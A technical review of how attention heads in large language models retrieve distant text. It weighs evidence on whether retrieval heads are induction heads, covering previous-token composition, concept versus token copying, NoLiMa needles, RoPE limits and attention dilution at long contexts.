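Here $\theta_\ell$ is the pair's rotation speed. In most heads, the height $A_\ell$ and phase $\varphi_\ell$ of each wave depend on the two tokens, so the score reflects their content. In fixed-offset heads, the unrotated queries and keys vary very little from token to token, so the heights and phases are nearly constant and the score depends almost entirely on distance. Attention concentrates where the waves peak together, which for a previous-token head is at a distance of one.

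The head's values still differ between tokens, so a head that attends one token back can supply the token identities that a later induction head matches against. Cheng and colleagues study how gradient descent produces this pair of heads in a simple two-layer model. But they fix the second head's keys to read only the first head's output. They therefore assume previous-token composition, and their theory can't show that a large model uses it for retrieval.

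In this arrangement, the previous-token head only has to attend one token back inside the needle, even if the question comes 50,000 tokens later. But it must be in an earlier layer than the retrieval head. One of the previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues show for Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 21 of 28, too late for its output to reach most of the model's layers. Finding previous-token heads in a model therefore doesn't show that its retrieval heads use them.

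Cheng and colleagues also found heads that attend preferentially at offsets of more than 500 tokens. But they place only about 0.1% of their attention at the preferred offset, far too little to pass the induction test by offset alone.

### Do induction heads depend on echo heads?

Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may instead depend on echo heads. They found that needle retrieval in Llama-2-7B-80K improved markedly when they gave a full cache to the top 1% of echo heads (about ten) as well as to the induction heads. They offer this dependence as one possible explanation, citing Olsson and colleagues.

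The suggestion doesn't fit either known induction circuit. The standard circuit relies on a head that attends to the previous token, not to an earlier copy of the current token. The alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2 does begin with that kind of attention, but RoPE models such as Llama-2 can't use it.

*RazorAttention* couldn't have tested whether retrieval heads depend on previous-token heads in the standard way. Every head keeps at least the last 4,000 tokens, so a previous-token head still has the token it needs. Truncating these heads should therefore do no harm even if retrieval heads use the induction circuit, which is consistent with the method's good results.

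The gain from echo heads could have a simpler cause, since any ten extra heads with access to distant text might have helped. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of induction heads from 5% to 8% in Qwen1.5-7B, accuracy rose by about 9 points, or about 3 points for each extra 1% of heads. A fair control would compare the top 1% of echo heads with the next 1% of induction heads in the same model.

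Echo heads might also help the model choose among several matches. Veitsman and colleagues propose an anti-induction circuit in which an echo head retrieves the preceding token that a previous-token head has stored. The model could compare this token with the current context to check whether it has found the right match. In that case, echo heads would depend on previous-token heads, and induction heads might not depend on either kind in the way that Tang and colleagues suggest.

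### What the needle's keys must contain

Oskin provides better indirect evidence. He hid seven-digit codes in long texts and edited the keys and values that Mistral-7B had stored before it answered. In one edit, he gave every distant token, including all seven digits, the same RoPE position. The model still retrieved every code. A head could not have used position to step from one digit to the next, so the stored keys and values must contain information about the digits' order. A previous-token head could supply this information by marking each digit with the one before it as the model reads the text.

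Two other edits also fit this account. When Oskin gave all the digits of a code the same key, attention still went to the right passage, but the model read none of the 16 codes. When he recomputed the keys and values by running the model on the needle's passage alone, it read all 16. The information the model needs to follow the digits can therefore come from within the passage, as the output of a previous-token head would.

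These edits come close to testing for composition, but they affect every head at once and don't isolate the preceding token. A head that found digits by their place in the code, such as third or fourth, could respond the same way. The preceding digit alone also wouldn't be enough to locate the next one in most cases. If the digits are random, about 94% of seven-digit codes repeat at least one digit. After copying a 4 that occurs twice, a one-token induction head would find two places that follow a 4.

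Oskin also traced connections between heads through their weights. Of the 248 heads he calls "key-carrier reader heads", 167 get their strongest input from heads in the first two layers. Those early heads give 49% of their attention to the previous token, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. This suggests that previous-token composition is common in Mistral-7B. But a strong connection in the weights doesn't show that the later head depends on it, and the 248 heads are a much broader group than the 16 reader heads that Oskin identifies with retrieval heads.

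### Choosing the right earlier occurrence

Oskin found the reader heads by running Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each head, he took the earlier occurrence of the current token that the head attended to and checked how often the token after it matched the model's own prediction. He chose 16 heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The two selections shared 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22.

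He then compared the heads with the text-only rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. Both choose only among occurrences of the current token, so the comparison assumes a one-token match. In about 10% of the cases where the heads gave a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, the chosen occurrence and the current token had different tokens just before them. After "to pay the", for example, the heads copied "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach".

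This is less striking than it sounds because the text rule always takes the longest match, so when the heads select a different occurrence, it can't have a longer match. Oskin acknowledges this but did not measure how often other occurrences share no preceding token. In the coach example, both phrases also have "to" two places before "the", so a head that tolerates one mismatch could connect them using nearby words.

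The heads' overall success is better evidence that they use more than nearby wording. They improved agreement with the model's predictions by about 1.6 percentage points over a fixed baseline. The best text-only rule gained 0.96 points, and copying from a random occurrence gained 0.3 to 0.5. The text-only rules that Oskin tried included one that compared broad classes of words and another that used a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens. Oskin suggests that the heads find the same scene or character. However, the comparison favors the heads because their output helps produce the predictions that he used to judge them.

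Oskin's attention measurements show that most of these heads attend more to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token than to the occurrence itself, which is where an echo head would attend. The table gives attention relative to a head's average at the same distance, so 1 means average attention. The label 18-0 means layer 18, head 0.

| Head | Token after a one-token match | Token after a two-token match | Earlier copy of the current token |
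|---|---|---|---|
| 18-0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 0.6 |
| 18-2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 0.7 |
| 20-6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 1.1 |
| 20-23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| 15-21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 16.3 |

Of the 13 heads, nine attend more to the token after the copy, as induction heads do, and four attend more to the copy itself. All 13 attend more strongly when more tokens match. The four echo-like heads might help explain why protecting echo heads improved retrieval in *RazorAttention*.

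Heads 18-0 and 18-2, which have the strongest induction pattern, are also among the eight best needle-test heads that Tran and colleagues list for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Even allowing for how many heads each list has in layer 18, two or more matches would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If the two models share pretrained weights, this is good evidence that some retrieval heads are induction heads.

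These heads don't follow the strict induction rule, however. A one-token induction head would treat every word that follows an earlier "the" alike, while the reader heads favor longer matches. Their attention also seems to depend partly on content. The basic circuit alone can't explain this. Previous-token heads could still supply part of the match, but Oskin didn't switch off any heads, so his study can't show how much they contribute.

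The distances were also short. In the disputed cases, the occurrence the heads selected was typically only 72 to 127 tokens back. In a 128,000-token text, attention to the needle peaked at layer 15, which contains one of the 13 heads, but Oskin did not measure whether the same heads were responsible.

### When several passages share a cue

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a task they can't solve by matching one token. Each prompt contains five "episodes" of three tokens, such as B A H and C A F. The middle token is always the same, while the first and last are unique, and 200 random tokens separate the episodes. The prompt ends with the first two tokens of one episode. If it ends with C A, the model should predict F, but an induction head that matches only A would find all five possible targets.

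Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B usually gave the correct target the highest probability of the five, though this was at best roughly 0.1 for Mistral and 0.002 for Llama. The other four targets often had smaller peaks. One would expect this if matching A raised the probability of all five targets and matching C A raised one of them further.

For the longer match, the key at F must contain information about both A and C. A previous-token head can supply A. C could come from a head that attends two positions back, a kind Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B, or from two previous-token heads in different layers, each moving C forward by one position. The query at the final A must also include information about C, which a previous-token head could supply. Previous-token heads could therefore matter more for this task than for basic induction.

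When Bajaj and colleagues disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, the probabilities often became more evenly spread across the five targets. Disabling random heads generally had less effect, though disabling 50 or 100 sometimes disturbed the results too. This suggests that induction heads help select the right episode. The experiment didn't target previous-token heads, and its prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long.

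Models sometimes make copying errors when a one-token match is ambiguous. Veitsman and colleagues asked models to copy randomized Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, in paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. Most copying errors began at ambiguous tokens. Yet the models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, even though these must also have contained ambiguous tokens such as "the". Meaning or distinctive phrases probably helped the models keep their place.

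Oskin tested a long-range version of this problem on Mistral-7B, using 32,000-token texts. Each text contained a needle and three competitors in the same format, and the question included a word that identified the right one. Oskin blocked attention to the needle until a chosen point in the prompt. When the model could attend to the needle from the identifying word onward, it retrieved all eight codes. When it could attend only from a point after that word but before the first digit, it retrieved only three or four. When attention started equally late but there were no competitors, it retrieved 14 or 15 of 16 codes.

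Attention from the identifying word may therefore select the right needle, and later heads may use the result when they copy the code. Their queries would then depend on earlier long-range attention, which is not part of the basic induction circuit. A second version of the experiment is harder to interpret. The model read 75 of 81 codes when the needle was visible from just before the identifying word, and none when it was visible only from just after. But with the needle visible only from just after the word, it also read none when there were no competing needles, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

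A composition test with several similar needles should therefore patch the retrieval head's queries as well as its keys. Patching only the keys could show that the head uses previous-token information, but might not reveal how it selects the right needle.

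## Retrieval heads that do not behave like induction heads

An induction head that matches tokens can find a needle only if the question or the unfinished answer repeats some of the needle's words. It also promotes the token it attends to, so it can't paraphrase the answer. Models can sometimes retrieve a fact when there are no repeated words to match and the answer must be worded differently from the needle. The heads that do this can't be following the strict induction rule, but they may not be the heads that the needle test detects.

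### Needles that share no words with the question

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a needle test whose question shares almost no words with the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

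The answer still appears in the needle, so a head could attend to "Yuki" and copy it as in an ordinary needle test, but finding the name is hard. Each position can hold information only about the text up to that point. "Yuki" comes before the opera house, so nothing stored at "Yuki" can link the name to Dresden. The position of "House" can hold both the place and the name of the person who lives next to it. A single head could therefore answer the question by attending to "House" and outputting "Yuki", which an induction head wouldn't do. Alternatively, one head could find the sentence and a later head could copy the name.

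Models find this much harder than ordinary retrieval. Modarressi and colleagues report that 11 models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens but lost more than half of their score at 32,000. GPT-4o fell less, from 99.3% to 69.7%. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results on both NoLiMa and QA-1, a more ordinary question-answering task. As texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on QA-1. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa and from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1.

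This would be expected if models normally rely largely on literal matching to find a needle. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NoLiMa also requires knowledge about the world, and both models fail most of its questions even at 4,000 tokens. But missing knowledge can't explain all the failures, since the paper's method, which adjusts RoPE according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1% without teaching it new facts.

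*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and asks the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. The citations would help researchers study heads, because a model that cites the right sentence but gives the wrong name has found the needle and failed at a later step.

Literal matching is even less useful when the needle isn't text. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) hides a secret number in a video, either in the speech or on a banner that appears for one second. It scores each head by its attention from the question to the needle, minus the same measure for an uninformative question. Most of the top 5% of heads were the same for both kinds of needle. A written question shares no text tokens with a sound or a picture, so these heads can't be matching identical tokens. They might still do something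 close to induction if the model represents spoken and written words similarly.

### Heads that write something other than what they read

Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa for the ablations in which their heads mattered far more than those chosen by token matching. They calculate how much a head's attention to position $j$ contributes to the logit of the correct token $y$:

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{tj}\, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

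Here $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. In the paper's example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives it 30% of its attention and contributes almost nothing to the answer, while the other gives it 8% and contributes 1.3. Token matching gives neither head credit, and ranking by attention wrongly places the first head above the second.

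We would expect switching off heads that promote the right answer to make the answer worse, so Gema and colleagues also switched off heads that promote the right token mainly from text outside the needle. This did little more harm than switching off random heads, which suggests that the source of the information matters. Switching off the top heads also left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts intact.

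Another control ranked heads by attention to the needle, ignoring what they write and whether the attended token matches the answer. Switching off the top 50 heads in this ranking cut Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. The score was 0.337 for the token-matching ranking on the same questions and zero for the ranking by output. More than half of the difference between those two rankings therefore seems to come from dropping the token-matching requirement. The rest comes from measuring the output, but this doesn't help in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking found the more important heads.

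These results are good evidence that the heads needed for NoLiMa are mostly not the ones that score highest on the needle test, at least in Qwen3-8B. They are weaker evidence about induction heads, because Gema and colleagues don't report induction scores. Their texts were also only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The exact list of heads is uncertain too, since the top ten from a causal test of individual heads included only two of their top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

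### Heads chosen by attention from the question

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues measure attention while the model reads the question, before it has written any of the answer. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of tokens in the relevant passages, a head's score is

$$\text{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A^{h}_{tj}$$

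or the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to those passages. A head that spreads 40% of its attention evenly over the right paragraph scores 0.4. It might still get no credit from the original retrieval score. Conversely, a head that attends to the needle only once the answer has begun gets a high retrieval score and almost no query-focused score. The two lists of heads can therefore differ because of when each test measures attention, even if the heads use the same matching rule.

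Heads that match by meaning do well on the query-focused test, but an induction head, which matches words, can also do well. If the needle and the question both contain "secret passphrase", an induction head at "secret" in the question should attend to "passphrase" in the needle.

Zhang and colleagues selected heads using 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Switching off the top 32 of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the top 32 heads selected using the needle test itself reduced performance on that test much less. Perhaps the model has more backup for copying than for finding the right passage.

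The selected heads can also be used for search. The model reads all the passages and the question, and ranks the passages by the attention they receive from those heads. Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so Zhang and colleagues repeat the calculation with "N/A" as the question and subtract the result. The table compares ways of choosing 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, and both measures run from 0 to 100.

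| Heads | BEIR ranking quality | LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads in the model | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| Original retrieval score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| Query-focused score, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| Query-focused score, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 |

Most of the gain on BEIR comes from the new score, even with data from the old needle test. On LongMemEval, more realistic data contribute about as much as the new score. When the model answered from only the top-ranked passages instead of the full text, its performance rose by more than 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, a test of claims about books. Both benchmarks use texts of about 90,000 to 120,000 tokens and require combining several pieces of evidence.

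Tran and colleagues object that a head can attend strongly to the right passage and even more strongly to a wrong one. Their contrastive score compares a head's attention to the relevant passage, $s^+$, with its attention to irrelevant ones, $s_i^-$:

$$\text{contrastive}(h) = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the score separates close competitors. Each of the 1,000 questions came with one relevant passage and 49 others that a search model had rated as similar to the question. Heads that only match words should do badly on this test, because the wrong passages often contain the same words.

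### Small overlaps at the top, larger ones below

Tran and colleagues compared the top eight contrastive heads with the top eight needle-test heads and found none in common in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Mistral-7B. This small overlap suggests two different kinds of head, but the lists cover only eight of each model's 1,024 heads, and longer lists overlap much more.

| Lists compared | Model | Length of each list | Shared | Expected by chance |
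|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused and needle-test | Llama | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| | | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Contrastive and needle-test | Llama | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| | | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| | | 64 | 30 | 4 |
| Contrastive and needle-test | Mistral | 8 | 2 | 0.06 |
| | | 32 | 19 | 1 |
| | | 64 | 35 | 4 |

Half of the top 32 contrastive heads in Llama are also among the top 32 needle-test heads, so the two tests are related but not interchangeable. When Zhang and colleagues selected query-focused heads using three separate samples of questions, any two lists of 64 shared at least 51 heads, compared with the 32 shared with the needle-test list.

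Tran and colleagues consider the lower-ranked heads unimportant because their method ranks passages best with fewer than ten heads. This is a good reason to use a short list for search, but not to ignore the other heads when comparing kinds of head, since Wu and colleagues had to mask about 50 heads to bring needle-in-a-haystack accuracy below 50%.

The overlap between the lists also depends on the choice of data. Tran and colleagues found that, in Llama, 27 of the top 32 contrastive heads were also query-focused heads and 16 were needle-test heads, so at least 11 were both. Zhang and colleagues, who used different questions, found only eight heads on both the query-focused and needle-test lists.

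In Mistral, head 0 of layer 18 has the strongest induction pattern of Oskin's reader heads and is among the top eight on the needle-test, query-focused and contrastive lists. If the Mistral versions share pretrained weights, a single head can have a strong induction pattern and be one of the best at telling relevant passages from similar ones. The top contrastive head in Mistral, head 21 of layer 15, is one of Oskin's echo-like reader heads.

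Depth is a better reason to think that some of these heads have different jobs. Tran and colleagues found their contrastive heads mostly in the middle layers, and could delete the last half of the model with almost no loss in ranking quality. The heads that Gema and colleagues found by measuring output are concentrated in the late layers of Qwen3 and Gemma-3-27B. It's plausible that middle layers find the relevant passage and later layers turn it into words. In an induction circuit, by contrast, a single head both selects a position and copies its token.

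### Active heads change from token to token

All the lists above are based on averages. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead records which heads meet Wu and colleagues' copying criterion at each step of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads meet it at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads meet it at least once. The sets of heads that meet it at consecutive steps have a Jaccard index of only 0.28.

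Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. The Jaccard index between the active heads and the top 20 by average score is 0.35, and it falls to 0.12 when they extend the fixed list to 100 heads. But the index has to be low when one list is so much longer than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were among the top 100, it would be only 0.13. The reported 0.1236 means that, on average, at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads are in the top 100. The active heads therefore seem to rotate mostly within a fixed pool, though a larger one than 20 heads.

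Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads separately at each step. This harmed needle retrieval much more than masking a similar number of top heads from the fixed list. The comparison favors the active heads, because the researchers chose them by checking which heads were attending to the correct token at that moment. Other heads took over after masking, including four to seven of the top 20, but masking 20 active heads still reduced accuracy to zero.

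None of this rules out induction. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, and the question was "What is the magic word?" Such identifiers use only 16 different characters, so short pieces of them can recur. When a piece recurs, heads that match one token would often fail where heads that match several succeed. The set of active heads could therefore change often, even if each head followed the same rule throughout.

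Lin and colleagues found similar changes on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Because the answer may not repeat the evidence, they measured attention to the relevant facts instead of token copying. They also used five heads at a time to choose which parts of the text Llama-3.1-8B could see. Choosing new heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed set. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set scored higher, 0.539 compared with 0.499.

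### Two routes for copying

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provide the best evidence that models copy in more than one way. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning. They compare this to human readers, who can sound out a word letter by letter or recognize it as a whole.

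To find concept heads, they write a series of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeat the random tokens and add "w", after which the model should predict "ax". In a corrupted version of the prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half, including "waxwing", so the model can no longer copy "ax" from earlier in the prompt.

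Feucht and colleagues take one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last repeated random token just before the second "w", and insert it into the corrupted prompt at the same position. Then they measure how much the probability of "ax" rises one step later. A head that carried only the next token, "w", wouldn't help much, because "w" is already in the prompt. A head that raises the probability of "ax" has probably carried information about the whole word. With $c_2$ as the word's second token, the concept copying score is

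$$\text{concept}(h) = \operatorname{mean}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2)\big]$$

The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens instead of a word, and measures the next token. Feucht and colleagues also tested whether heads could carry the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at least three times smaller than those for real words, so concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once.

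Token copying and concept copying scores are uncorrelated, and few heads rank near the top on both. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window", while a concept head attends to "ane", the first position at which the whole word is available to the model. But in Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends to the ends of words.

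Feucht and colleagues then switched off each kind of head while the model worked through lists of ten words. For example, the first list might be in French and the second in English, and the model had to supply the next English word. The table summarizes the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads off | Concept heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
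| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with meaning.

When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads, about 3% of the model's attention heads, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. In one example, "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension. The two-route account predicts this. The concept heads still carry the meaning of the next word or phrase, but the token heads no longer supply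 the exact wording, so the model produces a likely way to express that meaning. These examples show the effect at its clearest, because Feucht and colleagues chose to switch off 32 heads to produce paraphrase without stopping copying altogether.

Feucht and colleagues tested more directly whether concept heads carry meaning. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The two kinds of head are still related, and the same head ranks first for both scores in each Llama model.

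### Which route does a needle test use?

The answer probably depends on the needle. Only the token route can copy a random identifier, such as the one in Lin and colleagues' test or Bayram's passphrase, because a random string has no meaning. Either route could retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, as with the lists of English words. Removing token induction heads might destroy retrieval of a passphrase but only change the wording of the sandwich answer. Two teams using different needles could therefore remove the same heads and disagree about whether retrieval depends on induction.

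The original retrieval score also favors token heads. When the model generates the first token of "windowpane", a concept head attends to the last token, so the two don't match and the head gets no credit. It can get credit for the last token or for single-token words. A head that carries an entire answer could therefore score lower than one that copies it token by token.

However, needle-test heads don't seem to be only token heads. If they were, masking them should make the model paraphrase the needle. The misspelled name that Wu and colleagues saw fits a damaged token route, but in their needle tests the masked model also invented answers that weren't paraphrases of the needle. Either the model needs some of the masked heads to find or carry the needle's meaning, or the concept route doesn't work well over long distances. Feucht and colleagues' word lists are too short to distinguish these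 explanations.

A direct test would be to hide a passphrase, an ordinary sentence and a NoLiMa needle in the same text, then remove token heads and concept heads separately. The scoring method would need to count correct paraphrases, which exact matching would mark wrong.

### Is matching by meaning still induction?

These heads could still be induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' looser sense, which covers completing A\* B\* … A with B when the pairs are only similar. That definition came two years before the term "retrieval head", so it wasn't invented to explain away this evidence. Evidence from training also gives this reading some support. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

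The word-list task fits the looser definition well. After the model writes the English translation (A) of a French word (A\*), a concept head could find that French word, move to the next one (B\*) and promote its translation (B).

The NoLiMa example fits the induction pattern badly. "Semper Opera House" resembles "Dresden", so it could be A\*, but B\* should come after A\*, and "Yuki" comes before it. To call this induction, we would have to drop the requirement that the answer follow the match. Any head that finds something related to the question would then count as an induction head, and no retrieval experiment could show that a retrieval head is not one.

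The wider definition is testable only if it excludes heads that attend to a position because of what is there rather than what came before it. A head that attends to the opera house because it resembles Dresden is looking up related content, while one that attends to the word after the opera house could be doing induction. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* notes that NoLiMa already has a version that reverses the order of name and place. A loose induction head should do much better when the name follows the place, and a head that does equally well in both orders probably isn't using induction.

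The definition also needs a measure of resemblance that researchers fix before looking at the head's attention, such as a list of translations or the distance between word vectors in another model. Otherwise they can call anything the head attends to a match. And the head's output has to promote the item it attends to, or a counterpart of it. This requirement would exclude a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki", as well as query-focused heads that merely help the model identify the right passage.

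Concept heads would still have to pass such a test. In the word lists, a head could translate the seventh French word by counting to the seventh position in the English list, without matching the sixth pair. Leaving one word out of the English list would distinguish these two rules. A head that counts would then be off by one for the rest of the list, while a head that matches the previous word would recover at the next item.

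## Induction heads at long distances

Suppose a needle contains "Dolores Park" and the model writes "Dolores" in its answer 50,000 tokens later. An induction circuit's previous-token step still spans only one position inside the needle, but its matching step has to reach across all 50,000 tokens. If induction fails as the context grows, the matching step is more likely to be the cause.

### The local step and the distant match

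A language model processes text from left to right, so text after "Park" can't change the keys and values computed there. Adding 50,000 tokens after the needle therefore leaves the previous-token step unchanged. Any resulting loss of retrieval must come from the match, the query used in the match, or what later layers do with the copied token.

Adding text before the needle is different because the previous-token head at "Park" then has to pick out "Dolores" from tens of thousands of earlier tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives that, in this situation, attention at a fixed offset still peaks in the right place, but the peak gets lower with every extra token. Long texts can therefore weaken the previous-token step too, although a head with a strong enough preference for the preceding token would hardly be affected.

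Oskin describes a similar division of labor in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in which the keys and values record word order locally and a distant query finds the passage by its words and approximate location. The induction circuit could work this way, but so could other mechanisms.

### How longer texts dilute attention

A softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens. If the target's score exceeds the scores of $n$ equal distractors by a margin $m$, its share is

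$$A = \frac{e^{s+m}}{e^{s+m} + n e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-m}}$$

where $s$ is the score of each distractor. The table shows the target's share for $m = 8$, along with the margin it would need to keep half of the attention.

| Distractors | Target's share at $m = 8$ | Margin needed for a share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |

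In every row, the target gets about 3,000 times as much attention as any single distractor, so it is always the most-attended token. This head's induction score would fall from 0.97 to 0.03 while its retrieval score stayed perfect. With a cutoff of 0.3, the head would stop counting as an induction head at about 7,000 distractors, even though its matching rule hadn't changed. A researcher who saw induction scores fall while retrieval scores stayed high could wrongly conclude that a different kind of head was now doing the retrieval.

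The retrieval score can also mislead in the opposite direction. A head outputs an attention-weighted average of values, so a target with a 0.03 share of the attention supplies only 3% of the mixture. Later layers might still use the target's contribution if the other values mostly cancel out, but a score based on the most-attended position doesn't measure whether they do. Measuring how much the head's output raises the logit of the right token, as Gema and colleagues do, would be more informative.

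*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the margin a head needs grows with the logarithm of the context length, and argues that this margin will be hard to achieve with fixed weights. But each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to the required margin in the table, so a head could learn a margin large enough for the longest texts it is likely to process.

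### Real distractors are not equal

Some distractors resemble the target much more than others. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, keep the length of the context fixed and vary the share $p$ of distracting passages that are on the question's topic but don't contain the answer. If the target beats these hard passages by $\Delta_h$ and the easier ones by $\Delta_e$, and the distracting passages contain $T$ tokens in total, the attention on the right passage is roughly

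$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,T e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,T e^{-\Delta_h}}$$

Because the margins are in the exponents, a few hard passages can outweigh all the easy ones. In an example with 100 distracting documents, making 10% of them hard cuts attention to the right document by 76%. Accuracy can follow the same pattern. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with 128,000 tokens of context, mixing hard passages into repetitive filler. The first 10% of hard passages accounted for 58% of the total decline in accuracy.

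For an induction head, the hardest distractors are the tokens that followed other occurrences of the current token. Suppose the current token is "in", and 1,000 of 100,000 distractors follow an earlier "in". If the target's attention score before the softmax is 8 higher than every distractor's, the target receives about 0.03 of the attention. If its lead over those 1,000 is only 2, its share falls to 0.006. Repeated random sequences contain few such false matches, so an induction score measured across a gap of 50,000 random tokens could overstate how well a head performs induction over ordinary text of that length.

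Because distractor scores vary, one of them can also exceed the target's score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) bases a theorem on the assumption that distractor scores are independent draws from the same bell curve. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 2 and the target is 8 above its average. The highest of 100 distractors would typically be about 5 above average, but the highest of 100,000 would be about 9 above, higher than the target. The retrieval score would then fall as well.

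The paper tested its assumption that attention scores follow a bell curve by hiding a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distracting sentences and measuring the attention each sentence received. The bell curve was only an approximation. If very high scores are more common than it predicts, distractors will score higher than the target more often. Dependence between the scores could make this more or less likely.

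### What RoPE lets a head match from far away

RoPE rotates pair $n$ of a head's $h$ pairs of dimensions by $\omega_n = B^{-n/h}$ radians per token, where $B$ is a constant called the base. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn.

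The fast pairs help a head distinguish neighboring positions, because moving a key by one token changes their angles noticeably. But over a long gap those angles can take almost any value, so a fast pair may raise a matching token's score at one distance and lower it at the next. The slowest pairs rotate very little across thousands of tokens, so they can match content almost equally well at 100 tokens and at 10,000, but they barely distinguish one position from the next.

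Wu, Du and Peng define two kinds of failure that result from this conflict. In a semantic reversal, distance alone changes which of two keys scores higher for a query. For example, a query for "country" might score "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish the two positions. Giving more weight to the fast pairs makes insensitivity less likely but increases the risk of reversals. For a given comparison between two keys in a single head, Wu, Du and Peng derive a context length beyond which, under certain conditions, the head can't reliably avoid both failures.

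The induction circuit largely avoids this conflict by dividing the work between two heads. The previous-token head has to distinguish neighbors, but only at a distance of one token, where the fast pairs are reliable. The induction head has to match content over a long distance, but it can tell "Park" from "Dolores" without using position, because only the key at "Park" encodes "preceded by Dolores". The conflict would be much worse for a single head that found "Dolores" and used RoPE alone to attend to the token after it.

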